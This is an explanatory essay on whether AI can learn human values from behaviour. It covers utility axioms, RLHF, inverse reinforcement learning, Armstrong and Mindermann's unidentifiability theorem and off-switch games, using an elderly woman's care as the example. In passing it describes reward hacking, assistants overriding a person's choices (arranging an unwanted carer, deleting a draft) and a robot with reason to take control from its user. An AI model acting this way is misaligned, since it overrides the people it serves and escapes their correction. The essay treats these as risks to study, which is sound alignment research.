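# Can AI learn human values and judgement from behaviour, without assuming a fixed utility function?

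## What would it mean for a machine to learn human values?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want, or as people would want on reflection. Value learning is the part of the field that aims to build a machine that learns what people care about from evidence, such as their choices, their answers to questions and their ratings of the machine's work. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. Dewey worried that a machine whose only goal was to collect rewards could drift away from what its designers valued when they set up the rewards.

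*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) splits the problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a machine, and a normative part, which values would be right to encode. The two parts are harder to separate than they seem, because any method of encoding values assumes a view of what a value is, such as a number attached to an outcome or a way of thinking through a case.

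An 84-year-old woman lives alone and has fallen twice this year. Her son asks an AI assistant to plan her care. She has already sent two carers away. She would rather stay at home than move to a nursing home, which is a preference, meaning that she ranks one option above another. Her reason is independence, while her son wants her to move for her safety. Independence and safety are values, which are things a person takes to be reasons for choosing. A value is broader than a preference. Her concern for independence also bears on whether she should use the stairs, drive or manage her own money, but it doesn't settle any of these questions by itself. Weighing her independence against the risk of a broken hip takes judgement, which is deciding what matters, and how much, in a particular case that no rule settles.

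Judgement is easy to confuse with prediction and evaluation, which machines already do well. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper about AI in organisations, separates the three. Predicting might mean estimating whether a woman will fall again before spring. Evaluating means measuring something against a criterion, such as scoring a nursing home on an inspector's checklist. A machine could excel at both without judging whether the checklist contains what she cares about, or whether something missing from it, such as a garden or a cat, outweighs everything on it. The paper also distinguishes judgement from authorisation, the decision that the grounds are good enough to act on.

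### What a utility function claims about a person

Economists and decision theorists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If only the ranking matters, any numbers in the right order will do, so 1, 2 and 3 serve as well as 1, 2 and 300. When chance is involved, the gaps between the numbers matter too, because an option's value is the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way to measure the gaps, which is to offer the person gambles. This method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

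Suppose that the best outcome for the woman is to stay at home in good health, and give it the number 1. The worst is a bad fall at home followed by a nursing home, and it gets 0. Outcome B, a supported flat near her son, lies somewhere between. She now chooses between B for certain and a gamble with some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. At a 95% chance of the best she takes the gamble, and at 40% she takes the flat. If she is indifferent at 70%, the flat is worth exactly as much to her as the gamble:

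u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

An assistant that has this number can answer questions nobody has asked her. If her doctor thinks she has a 60% chance of managing safely at home, staying is worth 0.6 and the flat is better. If the chance is 80%, staying is better.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a thermometer. If the worst outcome were 1 and the best were 5, the flat would get 3.8 and every choice would be the same. For the same reason, an assistant cannot compare her utilities with her son's, or add them together, without some further assumption. He might also be indifferent at 70%, even though the move could be a heartbreak to her and a mild nuisance to him.

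All this assumes that she judges a gamble by its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified this assumption with a theorem. They proved that there is a utility function for which a person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility if and only if her preferences over gambles meet four conditions, or axioms.

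Completeness means that, for any two options, she either prefers one or values them equally. She may have no view on whether a shorter life at home beats a longer one among strangers, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers do not think rationality requires her to form one. Transitivity means that her rankings do not run in a circle. If she likes the flat at least as much as the nursing home, and home at least as much as the flat, then she likes home at least as much as the nursing home. The standard defence is that a person with circular preferences will pay a little to swap one option for the next until she is back where she began, but poorer. Some philosophers still see no reason why rankings should be transitive when a different feature stands out in each comparison, such as cost in one and company in another.

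Continuity rules out outcomes so terrible that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking for something better. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Independence has caused more trouble. It means that when two gambles share a possible outcome at the same probability, the shared part should make no difference to which one she prefers. In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices on which many people violate this rule. In the encyclopedia's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. Then they choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose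 the chance of $2,500. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the certain money is the better first choice only if 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500). The chance of $2,500 is the better second choice only if 0.34 × u($2,400) is smaller, so no utility function fits both choices.

Saying that a person has a utility function is therefore a substantive claim, and people make some ordinary choices that contradict it and see nothing wrong with them. A defender can reply that the axioms describe how a rational person would choose, not how people actually choose. That is a respectable position in decision theory, but it is awkward for value learning, because a machine that learns from real people has only their actual choices to learn from. The axioms also constrain the woman's preferences only on a single occasion. The word "fixed" in "fixed utility function" adds the assumption that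 she will have the same preferences after a winter in the flat.

### Behaviour as a source of values

In machine learning, the counterpart of a utility function is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. Developers train an agent to maximise the total. A policy is what the agent does in each situation. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) illustrates the difference with a friend driving to the airport through a neighbourhood the passenger does not know. The passenger cannot predict any of the turns, which are part of the driver's policy, but knows the car will end up at the airport, which is the goal captured by the reward function.

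The paper concludes from this that people may find it easier to spot a mistake in a machine's reward function than in its policy, because human objectives will probably stay about as complex as they are while the behaviour of capable machines grows more intricate. However, an airport is an unusually easy objective to state, and it is less clear that a good old age can be described briefly.

If nobody can state the objective, perhaps a machine can infer it from behaviour. Economists had this idea first, because they could not observe utility. In 1938 Paul Samuelson suggested building the theory of consumer behaviour on revealed preference. When a shopper buys one basket of goods although another cost no more, she reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. With enough purchases at enough different prices, an economist can work out her preferences without asking her. In 1967 Sydney Afriat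 proved that any finite record of purchases fits some utility function, so long as the preferences it reveals do not form a cycle.

Behaviour is an attractive source of data for machine learning because it is plentiful and people produce it anyway. An assistant with access to the woman's bank statements, phone log and front-door sensor would have thousands of her choices to learn from, and she might never have to answer a questionnaire about her last years. Inverse reinforcement learning is a technical attempt to learn values this way, by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

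But Samuelson wrote in 1948 that the shopper reveals her pattern of preferences "if there is such a consistent pattern". An observer also sees what a person chose but often has to guess what she turned down. A log showing that the woman sent two carers away does not show whether she was choosing privacy over help, saving money, or objecting to those two people. Treating choice and preference as the same thing also makes completeness true by definition, because a person who has to choose will choose something, even if she has no view. Most philosophers therefore take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. Gabriel adds that the preferences people reveal can be irrational, malicious or based on false information. A woman who has stopped asking for visitors may still want them, and Gabriel notes that people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid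 disappointment.

### How language models learn from comparisons

Today's best-known technique for fitting AI systems to human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to adjust language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the technique, explains that developers use data about people's preferences because nobody can write down a precise function for what people want from a model's answers. Developers usually train the model to imitate good sample answers first, and then carry out three more steps.

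*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a comparison in which a model produces two answers to the same query and a human annotator picks the better one.

Next, developers fit a reward model, a network that they train to predict which answer people will rate higher. It gives each answer a score r, and a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the choices:

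probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference in score between two answers to the same query, so the data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, much as the gambles could not determine the woman's 0 and 1.

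Finally, developers train the language model against the reward model to make high-scoring answers more likely. They subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without this penalty, the language model may settle on bad answers that score highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses this failure under reward hacking and overoptimisation. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

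*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the book, describes the process as converting noisy preference data into a latent (hidden) utility function. This describes the mathematics fairly, but the procedure does not test whether the annotators had a utility function, and the reward model will produce a score either way. The annotators are also comparing pieces of text. Someone who prefers one written care plan to another is not the woman in the house and has not lived with either plan.

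### Four ways to plan one woman's care

RLHF is one of many designs, which are based on four different ideas of where a machine's standard of value should come from. The example of the two carers the woman sent away shows how much these ideas differ.

Her family could write the utility function down. They might take 100 points off for a fall and one for every £50 spent, and add five for each visit from a friend. The assistant would then look for the plan with the most points. It would consider the carers only for their effect on falls, money or visits, and would ignore her reasons for refusing them. A plan that kept her in a chair all day might score very well. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on inferring utility functions from behaviour, gives a pessimistic view of this approach because even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results.

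The assistant could instead infer a fixed utility function from her behaviour, using the two dismissals, the bank statements and the phone log as evidence, and then maximise it. In Dewey's version, the machine keeps many candidate utility functions, gives each a probability and picks the plan with the highest probability-weighted average score. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that she refused the carers to protect her privacy and a 40% chance that she refused them because of the cost. Free daily care visits score 0.2 if the reason was privacy and 0.9 if it was money, for an average of 0.48. A fall alarm that she pays for herself scores 0.7 and 0.4, for an average of 0.58, so the assistant orders the alarm. This approach appeals to people because the machine might do better than the humans it learns from. *What is ambitious value learning?* argues that imitation could at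 best match human performance, whereas a machine that had learned what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do. To do that, the assistant needs to distinguish what she wanted from what she did by mistake.

In emulation, the machine reproduces human judgements, or the process behind them, without first recovering a utility function. The assistant would go through the case as the woman and her son might on a good day. It would ask her what was wrong with the carers, mention the neighbour who has a key, and notice that she minds help with washing far more than help with shopping. If she weighed things differently in March than in January because she had formed her preferences afresh when asked, the assistant would have no stored utility value that conflicted with the change. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) offers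 some theoretical support. It explains human conduct as predictive pattern completion, in which people do what fits the situation and who they take themselves to be. It compares reward functions to Ptolemy's epicycles, the extra circles astronomers kept adding to preserve a mistaken model of the heavens. The theory is meant to be simpler because the modeller does not have to choose a reward function. Simplicity is a merit in an explanation of what people do, but it does not show that a machine should do the same, since a faithful emulation of this family, for example, might include the son's habit of not listening.

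The last idea is to let the machine work out for itself what would be good, treating the woman's wishes, her son's wishes and the history with the carers as facts about the case. The assistant might decide that three more years of life outweigh her dislike of strangers in the house, and arrange a carer neither she nor her son had agreed to. If there are truths about value and the machine is better at finding them than people are, this could be the right plan. Gabriel doubts that this would be enough. Even if we were very confident in one moral theory, some people would still disagree, and he would rather look for principles that people with many different reasonable views could accept. The woman, for example, might still think the assistant was wrong about who should come into her home.

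## Can a utility function be inferred from what people do?

An assistant that tries to learn the woman's utility function from her bank statements and phone log needs a rule for inferring what she wanted from what she did. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of such rules, which look for a reward function that would explain her behaviour.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and compares it with similar mathematics that economists developed independently. Researchers in both fields describe a person's situation with a list of possible states, the actions available to her in each, the probability that an action takes her from one state to another, and a discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts the later it comes. They assume that she acts to maximize her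 expected total reward. In the simplest version, only the rewards are unknown.

A machine could copy her behaviour without inferring a reward function, but a reward function can be useful in situations the observer never saw. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant that learned to walk from demonstrations and then lost the use of two legs. An ant trained to imitate failed completely, while one trained on an inferred reward function learned to crawl. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The task was easier because travellers' main goal, reaching their destination, was already known, and only the trade-offs had to be inferred from the data.

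Even if the traveller is perfectly rational, many reward functions fit her behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell chose among these functions by looking for one under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Later researchers objected that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor, so it won't beat every alternative under the person's actual reward function. Most of them turned to a model in which people choose better options more often, but not always.

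### Three cups of tea in four

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe Boltzmann rationality as the most common model of this kind in machine learning. It takes its name from a distribution in physics:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × utility of the choice)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures rationality. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, she chooses the best option more often.

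Suppose the assistant has logged 100 of the woman's hot drinks, and 75 were tea and 25 were coffee. With only two options, the formula becomes:

probability of tea = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(tea) − u(coffee)))

For this probability to equal 0.75, the exponential term must be 1/3, so β times the gap in utility is ln 3, or about 1.10. Setting β to 1 and writing r for utility gives the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models. A developer who fits a reward model to annotators' choices is therefore solving a small inverse reinforcement learning problem, with two options and no later steps. If 75% of annotators prefer one answer to another, the reward model should score it about 1.10 points higher.

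The log determines only the product of β and the gap. A gap of 0.55 with β = 2 fits just as well, and so does a gap of 2.20 with β = 0.5. This hardly matters for one person, but it is another obstacle to weighing her wishes against her son's, because we cannot tell from the log whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully.

The 25 coffees can also be interpreted in two ways. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version, the person always picks the option that is best for her at that moment, and her choices look random only because the observer doesn't know everything she knows. An early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treats the same randomness as error. An assistant that hides the coffee tin therefore either takes away a drink she wanted on 25 occasions or prevents 25 mistakes, depending on the interpretation.

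The model also relies on assumptions about her options. If someone puts a second, identical pot of tea on the table, the formula cuts the chance of coffee from 25% to 14%, although nothing she cares about has changed. If the coffee tin had been empty for 50 of the 100 drinks, she would have picked coffee in 25 of the 50 cases where she had a real choice, so the true gap would be zero.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes an ambiguity in inferring a person's rewards that remains even if the observer knows exactly how she plans. The observer could assign every state an arbitrary number, add it (suitably discounted) to her reward whenever she enters the state, and subtract it when she leaves. For example, she might gain five points for walking into the kitchen and lose five for walking out. These changes cancel along any route, so her best choices stay the same and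 no record of them can reveal the numbers. Economists usually deal with this by fixing the reward of one action in advance. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets zero reward from it from then on, and measured all other rewards relative to that.

All these difficulties arise even if the observer assumes that the woman is trying to get what she wants. Without that assumption, stranger explanations would also fit the tea log.

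| Explanation | β | Utility of tea minus coffee | Predicted share of tea | Drink she would rather have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea lover | 1 | +1.10 | 75% | Tea |
| Contrary coffee lover | −1 | −1.10 | 75% | Coffee |
| Creature of habit | None: she ignores utility | Any number | 75% | Unknown |

A negative β describes someone who tends to choose whatever she likes less. A person brought up to deny herself treats, for example, might usually choose tea even though she prefers coffee. The creature of habit chooses tea three times in four, whichever drink she would enjoy more. The three women leave identical logs, but a machine designed to please them would serve them different drinks.

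### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. A planner-reward pair is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner, given that reward function, would produce exactly her behaviour.

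They also give the machine a perfect model of her environment and her full policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. The machine only has to split that policy into the right planner and the right reward function.

Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces her policy whatever reward function it receives, as in the earlier example of the creature of habit.

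The potential harm is large. Regret is the reward a machine loses by following its own policy instead of the best one, measured by the person's true reward function. Suppose the machine pours the woman's drinks and the gap is either +1.10 or −1.10. If it always pours tea, its regret per cup is 0 if she loves tea and 1.10 if she loves coffee. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 0.55 in both cases. For any policy the two regrets add up to 1.10, so the larger one is always at least 0.55. The same argument works for any reward function and its negative, so whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function compatible with everything it has seen.

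Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from a 2017 paper by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. It is a worst case and doesn't indicate how probable the bad reward functions are. The most original part of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, doesn't help rule out a planner that ignores all rewards. Most people would call that planner a silly hypothesis, and scientists usually use Occam's razor to set aside silly hypotheses that fit the data.

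### Why simplicity does not help

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A machine with a simplicity prior initially gives more probability to planner-reward pairs with shorter programs.

Suppose the assistant now sorts its log by time of day. The woman has tea at breakfast, lunch and supper, and coffee at eleven. A sensible reading might be that she likes tea better, and that the coffee is left over from an office job where everyone stopped for coffee at eleven. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs, which they call degenerate, and all three fit her timetable perfectly:

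- The planner ignores rewards and follows the timetable, and the reward function is zero everywhere. She wants nothing.
- The planner is greedy, meaning it takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function gives 1 to whatever she in fact does and 0 to everything else. She wants exactly what she does, down to the last cup, and has never made a mistake.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. She has never done anything except make mistakes.

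All three degenerate pairs have short programs. Starting from the simplest pair that fits her behaviour, a short piece of code can run the planner on the reward function to get her policy. Another short piece can turn that policy into any one of the degenerate pairs. So each degenerate pair's program is at most slightly longer than that of the simplest pair.

The final construction keeps the sensible pair and reverses both signs. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then:

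(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour, and its two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. A designer could easily spot a reward function of zero and forbid it. The reversed pair is much harder to spot because it has all the detail of the real one, including the old office and the eleven o'clock coffee. But a machine that maximised −R would work against everything she cares about.

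Armstrong and Mindermann considered some obvious fixes. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem, and neither does limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it would allow other degenerate pairs that spread the complexity between the two.

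They prove the results about the degenerate and reversed pairs for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the few operations used in the proofs are short to write. Some condition like this is necessary, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is written as a single 0. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is complex, and they argue for this from psychology. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of that bias for the particular person and goods, along with the sizes of hundreds of other biases.

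The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published its reviews of a draft of the paper. One reviewer pointed out that the worst-case theorem was already in Everitt's paper, and asked how large the constants hidden in the complexity argument might be. Their size matters because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. After reading the authors' reply, the same reviewer accepted that the sensible pair probably is complex. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims without any experiments on people.

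Whether or not the conjecture is true, simplicity alone doesn't identify the sensible pair. If it is true, a machine with a simplicity prior will favour the degenerate pairs. If it is false, the sensible pair might be among the simplest, but its reversal would be too. The minus signs don't show which pair is the sensible one, because each is the reversal of the other and nothing in the mathematics marks either as the original.

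### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further assumption. A person's behaviour is an "is", while her reward function, as they use the term, is an "ought", because it is the standard by which her behaviour counts as good or bad for her. To infer her reward function from her behaviour, an observer needs a normative assumption, one about what counts as rational or valuable that observation alone cannot supply.

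The gap remains when the assistant reasons with probabilities. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that β = 1 and 1% sure that β = −1, and thinks the woman is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. After seeing her choose tea enough times, it will have ruled out every combination except the tea lover and the contrary coffee lover. It will be 99% sure that she is the tea lover, and a million more cups won't change that, because the figure comes from its starting belief about β.

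*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to a theory in physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Both theories make the same predictions, so no observation could count against the angels, and a physicist needn't care about the difference. With preferences the difference matters a great deal, because a machine will act differently depending on which reward function it maximises. In a less fanciful example from a reader's comment under the essay, a machine might conclude that a man's coffee drinking is a mistake and that he would rather drink less. It might also conclude that his mistake is not taking heroin, since if he tried it he would behave as though he wanted it very much.

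Even looking inside a person's head may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob and expect to lose because of his confidence. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But that works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and a human brain has no such labels.

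In practice an observer would watch Alice in other games, such as ones where she knew Bob's cards. That would usually work, because the observer already assumes that she wants roughly the same things in each game and is not playing to defeat herself.

### Correcting for known biases

One remedy for not knowing the planner is to use what psychologists have learned about it. Owain Evans and colleagues built models that infer a person's preferences and some of her biases at the same time. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to immediate rewards. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes.

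A person's bias can even help an observer infer what she wants, if the observer knows which bias she has. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one she wants. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for the larger reward, which shows the observer her preference.

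Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The likely explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A machine that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

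In a series of papers, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate have studied how accurate the model of behaviour has to be. The standard models are known to be wrong in most applications, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines exactly which errors each model can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that, for a very wide class of models, arbitrarily small errors in the observed policy, the discount factor or the model of the environment are enough to remove any guarantee that the inferred reward function is close to the true one.

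The woman's drinks show how small errors can do this. If she chose tea 50.1% of the time, a miscount of two cups in a thousand would reverse her inferred preference. A change from 99% tea to 99.9% raises the inferred gap from 4.6 to 6.9, and that increase is twice the difference between tea and coffee in the original log. The discount factor matters for choices like tea at nine in the evening, because she may simply like tea, or she may prefer coffee but care about tomorrow morning. Skalse and Abate's result is about guarantees, so it allows for a method that usually works, as the one for Google Maps did. But one would want the guarantee for an assistant that reorganises an old woman's life around an inferred reward function.

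Tan and colleagues suggest replacing the list of biases with resource rationality, the principle that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. For example, a habit saves someone from planning the same thing every morning. A machine that starts from this principle would give little weight to the contrary coffee lover, since working out the best option and then avoiding it wastes brainpower. Tan and colleagues therefore think the principle may escape Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a way that a simplicity prior does not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) formalizes a related idea. It models a chooser whose attention has a cost, and derives a set of inequalities that her choices must satisfy if she is choosing optimally given that cost. The inequalities yield a set of possible utilities and attention costs,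 so some ambiguity remains even under this assumption.

Resource rationality is a good candidate for a normative assumption, but it is still an assumption. Tan and colleagues recommend it partly because it is an attempt to make sense of people as rational creatures and gives more weight to decisions they have thought about for longer. These are reasons for treating people in a certain way, and they can't be inferred from a record of what people do.

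### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried not to assume any particular bias. A neural network can learn to recognise faces without a list of facial features, so perhaps it can also learn a person's planner without a list of biases. They knew about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so they looked for the least they would have to assume.

They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This rules out some strange planners but not the reversed pair, because maximising R in every environment is the same as minimising −R in every environment. So they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the machine is given what the person wants in some tasks, learns her planner from her behaviour in those tasks, and uses it to infer what she wants in the rest. In the other, the machine starts with a planner trained to imitate a perfectly rational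 agent, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit what the person does.

The tests used simulated people on 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Some were rational. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also came in a noisy version. The researchers scored each method by computing the best plan for the rewards it had inferred, then measuring how much of the true reward that plan earned.

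A network that assumed perfect rationality earned 67% of the maximum reward on average, and one that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned 80%. Learning the biases helped. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards earned 90%, and learning it from a rational starting point earned 86%. However, the neural network was only an approximate planner, which lowered its score. With a rational demonstrator, an exact planner earned 98% and the network earned about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But the exact planner assumed rationality, and its score fell to 9% with a noisy demonstrator.

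In another version, the network learned the planner and the rewards together from scratch, without the rational starting point. With the rational demonstrator, it predicted 72% of the person's actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from rationality. But the rewards it inferred earned less than 3% of the maximum, compared with 89% for the other version, so it had learned almost nothing about what she wanted.

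This is close to an experimental demonstration of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, though no real people took part. It also shows the risk of judging such systems by their predictions. A developer who judged an assistant's model of a person by how well it predicted her next action would have picked the version that learned from scratch. Better planning networks might recover the reward lost to approximation, but they would not supply the missing assumption.

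### Keeping the machine unsure

Another reply is to try to make the machine behave well even though it cannot be certain of the reward function. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed what is now called an assistance game. A person and a machine are both scored by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The machine therefore has a reason to watch her, ask her questions and let her correct it. In the best-known special case, the off-switch problem, the machine must decide whether to go ahead with a plan or let the person stop it.

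The tea example shows why deferring can be better than acting without asking. Suppose coffee is worth 0 to the woman, and the machine assigns a 60% probability to tea being worth +1.10 to her and a 40% probability to it being worth −1.10. Pouring tea without asking has an expected value of 0.22. If the machine lets her choose and she always picks what she prefers, the expected value is 0.66, because she takes tea only when she prefers it to coffee.

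If she picks the better drink only 75% of the time, letting her choose is worth about 0.39, still more than 0.22. But if the machine were 95% sure that she prefers tea, pouring it would be worth 0.99 and asking only 0.77, so it would stop asking. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an argument by Smitha Milli and colleagues that a robot serving an irrational person's preferences should not always obey her. They add that such a robot would have a reason to take control away from her altogether.

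*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines a person with a different limitation, who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are close. If the woman could only notice differences larger than 1.5, she would not notice which drink she preferred and might choose either tea or coffee. The paper represents the value of deferring to such a person as a set of two payoffs, each with a small penalty, instead of a single number. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses the same analysis to argue that machines should work with incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty.

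Each of these calculations assumes something about her planner. If the machine believed that β = −1, letting her choose would be worth −0.17, which is worse than pouring either drink without asking. It would do better to find out which drink she would choose and pour the other. A machine that is unsure whether β is 1 or −1 will not find out by watching her, because the two explanations predict the same choices. Uncertainty makes a machine more cautious about mistakes it considers possible, so its designers still have to decide which mistakes it should consider.

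*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce the same archive of a person's past behaviour but call for different actions, any method that relies on the archive alone will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive gets. According to the paper, direct and reliable statements of preference can distinguish the two worlds, as can experiments or a justified restriction on which worlds to consider.

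Experiments help when people would behave differently in the two worlds in some situation nobody has tried yet, but not with Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs, which predict the same behaviour in every situation. Statements help if they are reliable, but saying "I'd like tea" is also behaviour, and the contrary coffee lover would say it three times in four. Taking her at her word means assuming that people generally mean what they say about their own wishes. That assumption is sensible, and developers who train models on human ratings make a very similar one about annotators.

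### How people manage it

People constantly infer what others want, and they are often right. When the woman's son sees her pour tea, he concludes that she wants tea, without considering whether she might be minimising her own satisfaction. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the theorem still applies to people, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

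This makes the result less pessimistic than its title suggests. A machine could be given the same assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that it would need only a few and could learn the rest from data. For the tea, "people usually choose what they like" is probably enough, since it rules out both the contrary coffee lover and the creature of habit, and Google Maps needed little more than that assumption.

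It is harder to learn from the woman sending the two carers away, because the assistant has to decide whether her pride is a bias that keeps her from the help she wants or one of the things she wants. Her son may call it a bias and her oldest friend may disagree, though both know her well. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who in 1974 asked people about the Allais choices, the pair of gambles that no utility function fits. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and some of them changed their minds after the researchers argued for one side. If an assistant had copied their assumptions about rationality at the start of the session, some of those assumptions would have been out of date by the end.

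## Do people have fixed preferences for a machine to find?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about a machine that cannot tell which reward function a person has, but it assumes that she has one. Since the 1960s, psychologists have collected evidence that people often have no ranking of their options until somebody asks for one. They then construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

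An assistant planning the 84-year-old woman's care would need to know whether she already has a ranking of her own home, the supported flat and the nursing home, or works one out when someone asks. If she already has one, better inference should bring the assistant closer to it. If she works it out when asked, her answer depends partly on the wording and timing of the question. Two assistants that asked differently could then report different rankings, even if both reported her answers correctly.

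### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Some of the best-known evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered 173 students pairs of bets that were worth almost the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet gains $3.95 and the long shot $3.94.

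From each pair of bets, the students first picked the one they would rather play. Later they saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A person with a utility function should ask more for the bet she prefers. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because careless people should also sometimes ask more for the safe bet after choosing the long shot, and 144 students never did. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people naming a price start from the amount they could win, here $16, and don't come down far enough, while people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning.

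The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to get rid of preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed 13 possible explanations, including that the students had no real money at stake and that the experimenters were psychologists. They ran the experiment again with real money, and the reversals persisted.

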